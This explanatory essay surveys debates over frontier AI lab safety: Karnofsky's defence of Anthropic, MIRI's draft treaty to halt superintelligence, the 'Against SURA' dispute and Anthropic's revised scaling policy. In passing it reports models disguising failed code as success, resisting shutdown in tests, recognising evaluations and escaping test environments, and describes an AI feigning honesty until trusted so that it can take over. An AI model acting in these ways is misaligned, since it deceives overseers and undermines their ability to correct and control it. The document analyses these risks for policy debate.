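Karnofsky's optimism comes partly from Open Philanthropy's campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed, because the change was fairly cheap and protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky guessed that about half had kept their pledges, maybe more. He called this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme, and said it aimed to make a bad situation better rather than good. AI companies may be harder to embarrass. Wiblin pointed out that xAI's model Grok had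 started calling itself Hitler in 2025, and that the company was still in business and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky accepted that some companies would do less than others.

He also conceded that Anthropic's measures may make little difference if they stay at Anthropic, since a couple of other companies will probably have models about as good. His case for the lab therefore depends heavily on whether others adopt its methods or it persuades governments to require them, and outsiders can check at least some of that.

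#### Do small improvements add up?

Yudkowsky's log odds help show why Karnofsky values small steps. A safety measure that raises the log odds of survival by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points if the chance of survival is 50 per cent, but only about a tenth of a point if the chance is 1 per cent. Someone who thinks the odds are even therefore has good reason to care about many modest measures, while someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent will look for something much bigger.

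Wiblin worried that the most reckless company might decide the outcome whatever the others did. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police have to follow rules that criminals ignore, yet crime has not brought down civilisation. If the leading companies took moderate precautions and the careless ones lagged behind, he would expect the leaders' AIs to detect and stop most rogue systems. He admitted that careless companies would be a problem if they were not behind. He also saw biological weapons as a serious exception, because a small group could do enormous harm and defence is difficult. The police comparison gives some reason for hope, but police have never faced criminals far cleverer than themselves.

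### Which of the 2023 conditions still hold

Karnofsky was partly hopeful in 2023 because the most capable models at the time had a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He thought pretraining gave them human-like concepts, including the concept of doing what a supervisor intends, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning gave them few chances to benefit from deception. Labs had also done little training on the outcomes of long tasks, because it was unwieldy. But he guessed that the situation would get worse.

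The first of these conditions no longer held by 2025. Reinforcement learning had become much more important, particularly in "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through problems step by step before answering. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had always expected its role to grow. He had also expected labs to give models very open-ended goals, such as making money by any means over a long period, and to reward them for the result. He believed this would produce power-seeking AIs.

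As far as he could tell in July 2025, the labs had not taken that approach. They mostly trained on fairly short tasks with easily checked results, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, because these were working better than he had predicted. The condition about long tasks therefore still roughly held, although he expected the tasks to lengthen, perhaps to days. That evidence is now more than a year old. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it noted that models could by then carry out long series of actions on their own. A model may learn to do this from short exercises, so the ability doesn't prove that labs had begun training on long tasks, but it makes the condition harder to rely on.

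Short tasks had not kept the rewards accurate either. Karnofsky said that models asked to write a program would sometimes knowingly disguise a failure as a success. He thought they had learnt this from training that rewarded them for appearing to succeed, which was the sort of lesson the essay had warned of. He compared the models to a software engineer who has learnt to cut corners and play office politics but has no plan to take over the world, and he did not take their behaviour as a sign that they wanted power.

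In his view, people who looked for power-seeking had found little of it by then. Models sometimes resisted being shut down in tests, but researchers disagreed about what this meant. He thought the models of that time were too unreliable to be hiding a larger plan, but said there was a high chance that different training would later produce AIs that do seek power. His observation supports the essay only for the models of mid-2025.

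AI's slow approach to human-level ability did help Karnofsky's case. Some earlier writers had expected AI to far surpass human intelligence almost as soon as it reached it. Karnofsky estimated that AI had passed the low end of the human range around GPT-4 in 2023, and that researchers had since had two and a half years to study models that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. The essay's first stage requires such a period. But a slow approach to human level doesn't show that progress will stay slow once AIs do most of the research.

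Politics has become less favorable to AI regulation since 2023. That year, leading scientists and the heads of the top AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain held an international AI summit. Karnofsky said in 2025 that even moderate attempts at regulation had since met "incredible hostility". In a 2026 post on Anthropic's policy, he regretted how little interest there was in rules strong enough to keep the risk low. This makes it less likely that clear evidence of danger will lead governments to act, which is one of his three routes to safety. The evidence may also be unclear. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and an AI's hidden aims would be harder to study than its knowledge of biology.

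### Soares's doubts about useful, harmless AI

Nate Soares of MIRI disputes that an AI could do important alignment research without becoming dangerous, and the rest of the scenario depends on that step. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky 2023) summarizes a long discussion that he and Karnofsky began in late 2022. Soares reviewed the summary before Karnofsky published it.

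Karnofsky chose a training method he considered unusually safe. Developers would build a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the assumption that pretraining alone would make it capable of excellent alignment research. They would then train it to imitate a particular researcher, whom the two men called Alice, with about ten rounds of reinforcement learning. If this had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think the world might get lucky with more realistic methods. At 10 per cent or less, he would agree that luck was not enough.

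Soares expected the method to fail. When Alice reaches a problem nobody has solved, she asks what she is really trying to achieve, removes obstacles and gathers whatever might be useful later. He argued that an AI must learn these habits to do original research, and that they serve almost any goal, including a dangerous one. The habits appear throughout human writing, so a model learns them easily.

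Soares thought a model would have much more trouble learning Alice's decency. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a clever person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would usually hinder that plan. The two behave alike in ordinary situations, so the training text does little to teach the model which one Alice is. The difference would appear only when the AI had the power to do something drastic.

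Soares was about 85 per cent confident of this. Karnofsky could imagine reaching perhaps 70 per cent after much more thought, but he did not hold that view. He believed avoiding outrageous acts might be fairly easy to learn, and that an AI could do good research without rethinking its own goals. They tried to agree on evidence that would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AIs trained with roughly the methods of the time made major contributions to serious alignment papers while remaining silly in other ways. Karnofsky would reconsider if AIs regularly led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares doubted the test would be clear, because he considered much of what people call alignment research hopeless.

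A later reviewer of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* asked why a small amount of reinforcement learning should be enough, given the success of o1 and o3. The reviewer also thought Karnofsky was relying on an imperfect imitation of Alice. A very good imitation might do whatever a person would do with enormous power, and a poor one might be useless for research. The reviewer concluded that neither Karnofsky nor Soares had a decisive argument but that it would be unwise to ignore the danger, which seems right. The example is also less reassuring than it was in 2023, because reinforcement learning is now used more heavily. Even if Karnofsky was right about ten rounds of imitation, he would need a separate argument for models trained far more on results.

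Soares's overall pessimism does not depend on this dispute alone. He writes in *A central AI alignment problem* that success seems to require clearing many technical, political and moral hurdles. When Wiblin raised a similar point, Karnofsky replied that the hurdles are connected, because if people get past the first and have safe AIs of human ability, those AIs can help with the rest. This is a fair answer to anyone who multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but it makes success depend even more on the first step.

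### A plan with known holes

Karnofsky admitted in 2023 that his scenario lacked "security mindset", the habit of assuming that an opponent will find any weakness. He was describing things that could work, and he knew readers could easily name ways for them to fail. Such a scenario can support a claim that success is possible, but it's a poor basis for telling a lab that its safeguards are sufficient. The bednet comparison also fails here because mosquitoes, unlike such an opponent, don't study the net and plan around it.

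Karnofsky replies that an AI of roughly human ability would also have a hard time. In a private document that Wiblin quoted, he imagined himself in the AI's place, with three other AIs watching him and somebody probing the inside of his brain, and thought he would consider a takeover hopeless. But earlier in the same interview he had described a much better strategy for such an AI, which is to be helpful and honest until people trust it with everything. Its overseers would have to detect its intentions without any misdeeds to go on, and they might never get convincing evidence against it.

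### Could any lab pass?

Almost any company can point to some safety work and say that a rival would have done less. Nobody can observe what the rival would have done in its place, so a good-enough standard might seem to excuse everything.

Applied properly, the good-enough standard also counts the harm a lab does by spurring on its rivals and makes no allowance for good intentions. But the lab usually chooses the comparison. An outsider can ask it to say in advance what it expects would happen without it, how its work is supposed to lower the risk, and what evidence would show that this had failed. For Anthropic, such evidence would include competitors ignoring its cheaper safety measures and governments not requiring them.

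Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people shouldn't trust somebody who works at an AI company, himself included, and should judge the arguments instead. Wiblin replied that outsiders mostly lack the information to judge them.

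## Calls to halt development, and the case against stopping alone

Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, thinks people can decide whether the labs should carry on without inside information about them. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every mental task. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared the title to a warning that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. He said a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but common sense is to stop first and discuss the exact odds afterwards.

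### Why MIRI thinks no lab should continue

Soares argues that AI systems learn tendencies rather than learning to follow instructions. Developers train a model on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and it picks up whatever helps to solve them, which can include hoarding resources and cheating. An AI far more capable than people could wipe them out without hating them, just by competing for the same resources and winning. He thinks today's models are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Like Yudkowsky, he expects no second chance once an AI could succeed.

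The argument applies to Anthropic as well as its rivals, because a company with good intentions trains its systems in much the same way as a careless one. In *Will AI Kill us All?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares told the host, Jon Bateman, that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to make AIs smarter than any human, not chatbots. In the Exame interview, he compared their safety teams to alchemists fitting extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but doesn't make the potion of immortality work.

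The comparison with alchemists assumes the point that Soares and Karnofsky dispute. Alchemists' methods could never have achieved what they were attempting, and Soares believes the same of present methods for aligning a superintelligence. He worked on that technical problem for about a decade before giving up on it. If Karnofsky is right that safe AIs of human ability could take over the research, modest safety measures might last long enough for someone to find better ones.

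Soares repeated his case in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, published on 21 October 2026. He does not think human extinction is inevitable, but he put the chance that AI causes it within ten years above 50 per cent, and said he had paid nothing into his pension for a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to work instead on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

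Others who worry about AI give lower figures. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* cites estimates of around 10 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and more than 10 per cent from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would also fail an adequacy standard, which makes the gap less important to MIRI's demand. Anyone who accepts that figure and keeps building frontier models has to argue that stopping would make things worse.

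### What the draft agreement would prohibit

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt that would last until AI development could go ahead without a risk of extinction, war or misuse by malicious actors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty's fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so.

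The draft sets limits in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, because inspectors can estimate how much computation a project uses but cannot measure how close it is to superintelligence. It sets a stricter limit for post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time to reach this on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
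| More than 10²² | Developers must report the run and accept monitoring | About a week |
| More than 10²³ | Banned for post-training | About ten weeks |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned for all training | About two years |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. The times are based on each chip doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, which is faster than chips would work in any real training run.

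These limits are far below what the labs do now. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025. Under the draft, nobody could train another model with as much computation as GPT-4, so the three labs would have to stop training new frontier models.

Better algorithms and chips would gradually let developers do more with less computation. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that would greatly reduce the computation a general-purpose model needs. Narrow work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation could continue.

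#### Checking and enforcing it

MIRI concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft relies on tracking hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A joint technical body would track chips from production to destruction. Countries would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size is typical of a well-funded university laboratory.

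Anyone planning a training run above the first limit would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese on-site inspectors would both have to approve the run. The technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run if it found something alarming. If inspectors could not establish what a building's chips were doing, the building would have to close. To catch secret projects, the draft adds short-notice inspections, protected whistleblower channels and the two countries' own intelligence services.

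Some small projects would still escape monitoring. Sixteen chips could pass the reporting limit in about a week, but they would need years to reach the level at which all training is banned. This gap therefore matters mainly if algorithms improve a great deal despite the restrictions on research.

A country accused of violating the agreement would have five days to respond. If the violation were proven, the governing council could impose closer monitoring, confiscate hardware or apply sanctions. As a last resort, countries could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities building superintelligence. MIRI reasons that governments which understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them other options first. A mistaken accusation could still be very dangerous.

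The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Because short-notice inspections would need the council's approval, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

#### Would anyone sign it?

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. It suggests that the two countries first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they could test verification methods together and negotiate binding limits.

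Many of the draft's provisions come from nuclear treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. These treaties show that rivals can let each other's inspectors in. They offer less support for MIRI's central demand, that the two leading countries in AI give up their own frontier programmes, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

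MIRI responds to the objection that governments lack the will by saying that this is often true of a policy "right until it suddenly isn't". A crisis, a near miss or public pressure might change it. Soares also told Exame that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis, and he pointed to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause and to remarks by Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology. These are signs of interest, but they give little indication of whether either government would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

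### Asking governments and asking a lab

Every duty in MIRI's draft falls on a country. Soares's demand in October was also addressed to governments. A lab could, without contradicting itself, lobby for such a coordinated halt and keep building until one took effect.

A lab could stop on its own tomorrow, without a treaty, but others could still build superintelligence, and the book's warning applies if *anyone* does. The lab would no longer be adding to the danger, yet most of the danger would remain. An adequacy standard would still require the lab to stop if it cannot build safely, while under a good-enough standard the decision would depend first on what its rivals would do next.

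Some campaigners have asked the companies for a promise that falls between these two demands. StopTheRace.ai called a protest outside AI company offices for 21 March 2026 to ask each company to commit to stopping if every other AI company agreed to do the same. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this a reasonable request in *Open Thread 424*, though he thought a mutual pause very unlikely. He reported that Demis Hassabis had informally agreed to something like it, which was why the protesters left Google DeepMind out. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not include an explicit commitment.

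A company gives up almost nothing by making such a promise as long as one competitor refuses, so the promise is weak evidence of restraint. It could still be useful to a government considering a halt, because it would tell the government in advance that the companies had agreed not to resist.

### Karnofsky's case for conditional pauses

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky published "We're Not Ready", an essay on pausing and on the safety policies that labs had just begun to write. He favoured the conditional pauses in those policies, largely for political reasons. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous, or whether it will be at all, can still accept the same conditional rule. Those who expect no danger for decades can expect the rule to impose no burden in the meantime, while those who expect danger next year can expect it to take effect soon. Karnofsky thought this could win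 much broader agreement than an immediate pause, and that broad agreement would make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

The forecast has mostly failed so far. The labs' policies influenced some laws, but Karnofsky conceded in 2026 that there was far less political will than he had hoped to slow AI down as much as safety requires. He thought some of the original hopes for the policies now looked untenable, though he did not consider the matter settled. He thought the same events counted even more strongly against the people who had demanded an immediate pause, because he had seen almost no appetite for one.

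Karnofsky's critics replied that nobody had given the two approaches an equal trial. One guessed that around 60 per cent of the talent and money in AI safety had moved to conditional plans, such as developing tests to determine when a lab should stop. Another objected that Karnofsky treated political will as outside a company's influence. This critic argued that a pause would have more support if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public that it was possible and desirable.

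Both criticisms are fair, but they do not show that a campaign for an immediate pause would have worked. The politics have also changed since Karnofsky gave his verdict. By the autumn Amodei himself was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" in two essays. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the second in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Alexander's objection to stopping alone

As calls to slow down spread in autumn 2026, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for a strategy he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI. As he describes it, the strategy makes three demands:

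- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- Its employees should resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
- A country that understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI even if its rivals carry on.

Alexander objects that the strategy has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and thinks it would be the best outcome. But he expects it to fail, and believes that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C. In Plan C, companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to make their most powerful system safer. They release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

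A global pause needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, while the fallback needs people inside the leading companies who take alignment seriously. If those people resign, or if the most careful company drops out, the fallback gets worse, and Alexander thinks leaving might even reduce the chance of a global pause. In his view, leaving makes sense only if one accepts at least some of four claims: that alignment is close to hopeless under the fallback, that racing is wrong whatever its results, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

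#### How good is the fallback?

Let *q* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance of survival if there is one, and *c* the chance of survival under the fallback if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*. A unilateral stop is worthwhile if it raises *q* enough to make up for any fall in *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would bring a 95 per cent chance of survival. One lab's stop would raise the chance of a pause to 12 per cent. If the fallback, development without a pause, offers a 60 per cent chance of survival, the stop does net harm once it lowers that figure by more than 0.8 of a percentage point. If the fallback offers only 10 per cent, the stop can lower it by 1.9 points, nearly a fifth of its value, before doing net harm. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism therefore has little reason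 to protect the fallback, while an optimist has a lot to lose if it is weakened.

In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback a 90 per cent or greater chance of working. He started from his overall risk estimate of 25 per cent and guessed that a world with such a plan would face rather less than half that risk. Habryka thought it extremely wild to expect anybody to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

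Even that lead may be an overestimate. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) attributes much the same plan to Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month. With a lead that short, no lab could carry out the plan that the 90 per cent estimate refers to.

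### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He doesn't consider "someone else would do it anyway" a good enough reason, because it would excuse almost anything. He also rejected Alexander's parallel between working at a lab and paying to use its models, since one person's use contributes very little to the danger.

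He does not treat this rule as absolute. He accepts that a large enough benefit might justify doing something wrong, but he asks people to admit that it is wrong when they do it.

The two men agree more on strategy than the tone of their essays suggests. Like Alexander, Mowshowitz supports a global pause and wants a fallback. He says Alexander's strongest point is that a pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's hope lies in the alternative. He agrees that the fallback would suffer if every careful person and company followed the strategy.

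But nobody is choosing for every careful person at once. Mowshowitz thinks a single resignation, or one company's partial stop, might help or harm the fallback, but he expects reasonable versions to help slightly. Public awareness and informed politicians would be useful under either plan. He also denies that there is a consensus for the strategy Alexander attacks and says few people support the full version.

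Mowshowitz is much less confident than Alexander that the fallback would work. Both imagine developers stringing together imperfect methods until AIs can take over the alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks that might be possible but sees several ways it could fail. The methods might not work even if applied well. The labs might apply them badly, which he considers very likely given how they operate now. Or people might solve alignment and still use the resulting AIs in a way that ends in disaster. He is uncertain about all this, and thinks somebody else could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent.

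Alexander's argument therefore holds only if the fallback has a good chance of working, a careful lab's lead is worth something, and rivals keep racing when that lab stops. Mowshowitz's practical argument holds only if departures change opinion without doing much damage to the labs people leave. Otherwise, he could still say that building the technology is wrong, but not that leaving improves the odds.

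#### What the resignations suggest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning much like Soares's. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that this was the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which people who had privately agreed began to say so. This is a little evidence against the claim that quitting achieves nothing. But it is only one case, and the public had other reasons for alarm, because AI models had recently escaped from test environments and attacked real systems.

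David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at a culture he considered nowhere near careful enough. His warning reached a large audience through *The Ezra Klein Show*, but OpenAI lost someone willing to say such things inside the company, which is the kind of loss Alexander fears.

#### Pausing for a while

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback plan amounts in practice to an openly aggressive race. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Any company can claim to be the good guys, which is a good reason to distrust one that volunteers for the role. But this doesn't show that the results would be the same. A lab that spent its lead on safety would behave differently from one that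 did not, though outsiders would find out which kind they had only near the end.

The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab stop its capability research, announce the pause, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with every competitor, and would offer to adapt that definition as others joined. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

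A pause like this puts much less at risk than the permanent stop Alexander describes. The lab keeps its staff and income, and may lose only part of its lead. The pause also tests the claim that rivals would carry on regardless, which defenders of the labs usually make without evidence. How much the lab loses still depends on the size of its lead. If Anthropic's is less than a month, as CA23 expects, even a short pause could erase it.

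Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is easier to ask for. To keep such a promise, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he doubts that companies act on such evidence. His own proposal has a similar difficulty, since the lab would need the same evidence to decide whether to resume training.

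## Safety policies and the promise to pause

A lab that tried Irving's pause would have to guess what its rivals were doing before it could resume training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which made a much simpler promise in 2023, now has a similar weakness. It requires the company to delay its most advanced models in two situations, and Anthropic can recognise either one only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

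### The pledge of 2023

The first RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund describe the policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

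The pledge was clearest for the least dangerous models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in once it knew more about such models. Anthropic has since written that it expected from the start that some later safeguards, such as stopping a foreign state from misusing a model, would be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped governments would have recognised the danger by then and would help.

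Karnofsky had worked out the general idea of such policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's introduction to the idea, which he quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, already suggested an escape clause. A company could keep building more powerful models if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

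Anthropic included an exit of this kind in version 2 of the policy, published in October 2024. Under section 7.1.7, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

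That clause matters for the later dispute because it shows that the pledge was conditional from at least 2024. It also set out what Anthropic would do if competition made the pledge too hard to keep. In 2026 the company instead rewrote the policy, and conceded in the new text that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

### Changes before the rewrite

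Anthropic had adjusted the policy several times by then. Version 2 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It no longer automatically required stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own, only further tests. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made testing frequent at the expense of thoroughness.

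The May 2025 change is more awkward for Anthropic. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards into force for the first time that month, but it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than by theft.

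This argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky has also written that protecting the models from skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. A company may drop a requirement because the requirement is unnecessary or because the company cannot meet it. When the change comes in the month the requirement takes effect, outsiders have no good way to tell which reason was decisive.

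By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, the level at which AI can do the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this level, but said that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published version 3.0 of the RSP two weeks later.

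### When Anthropic now has to delay

Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, retains these commitments. They cover three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
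| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Here, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic compares the new speed with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research.

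Doubling the speed of progress is demanding because yearly gains multiply. Suppose that each year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI was doing much of the research but overall progress stayed level or slowed because other sources of improvement were running out.

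The commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards, so the policy would not require it to wait. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy. It is also the most likely situation if the critic CA23 is right that the company's lead is less than a month.

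The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Now a delay is compulsory only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies, so doubt leaves it free to continue. It concedes that it will often lack that information and will have to use its judgement.

A model that helps people make biological weapons does not trigger a delay either, unless it also meets the definition of "highly capable". But Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on such models, whatever its competitors do.

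Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it could, noting that this had always been true. In the current text, the company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In November, it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called proactive, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will use its freedom to pause, but outsiders cannot hold the company to pausing as they could if it had promised to.

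### What became advice for everyone

Much of what the old policy required of Anthropic is now on a list of recommendations for the whole industry. How far the industry list goes beyond Anthropic's own depends on which of four kinds of dangerous ability a model has.

For a model that could help someone with undergraduate science training make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic's own promises are nearly the same as the recommendations for every developer, and it expects to meet the recommendation. The two differ more for a model that could replace one of the few hundred experts in the world needed to design a new weapon. In that case, every developer should be able to argue that even a well-funded team could not reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.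 Anthropic itself promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to share the most worrying scenarios with policymakers.

The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Under the recommendation, a company should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all its important development work, use AI to search those records for trouble, test how its models behave and publish the findings. These steps may all be useful, but a company could complete every one and still be unable to argue that it has reached the recommended level of safety.

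Some thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for new weapons that a model would reach by giving significant help in making something far more destructive than COVID-19. By July the weapon only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model also had to substitute for scarce expertise, which makes it harder to reach.

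Anthropic had a quieter option. It wrote that it had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. As a result, the public can compare Anthropic with its own description of what an adequate industry would do.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

The new policy relies much more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must state whether Anthropic thinks it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

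The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a report is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve it. Anthropic then has to describe its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This keeps part of section 7.1.7, which let the company lower its safeguards only if it was open about the danger and pressed for government action.

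Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers its precautions only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is unusually candid, and someone applying an adequacy standard would ask what probability "very unlikely" stands for.

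Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that public readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may have no financial stake in the company, they see a nearly complete text, and they can publish their disagreements. But they cannot stop a release, and their comments may arrive after the company has decided. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

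Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates, is meant to put pressure on the company itself. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to reach them. In February it set a goal of finding, by January 2027, more ways round its biological-weapons filters than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October with an automated system.

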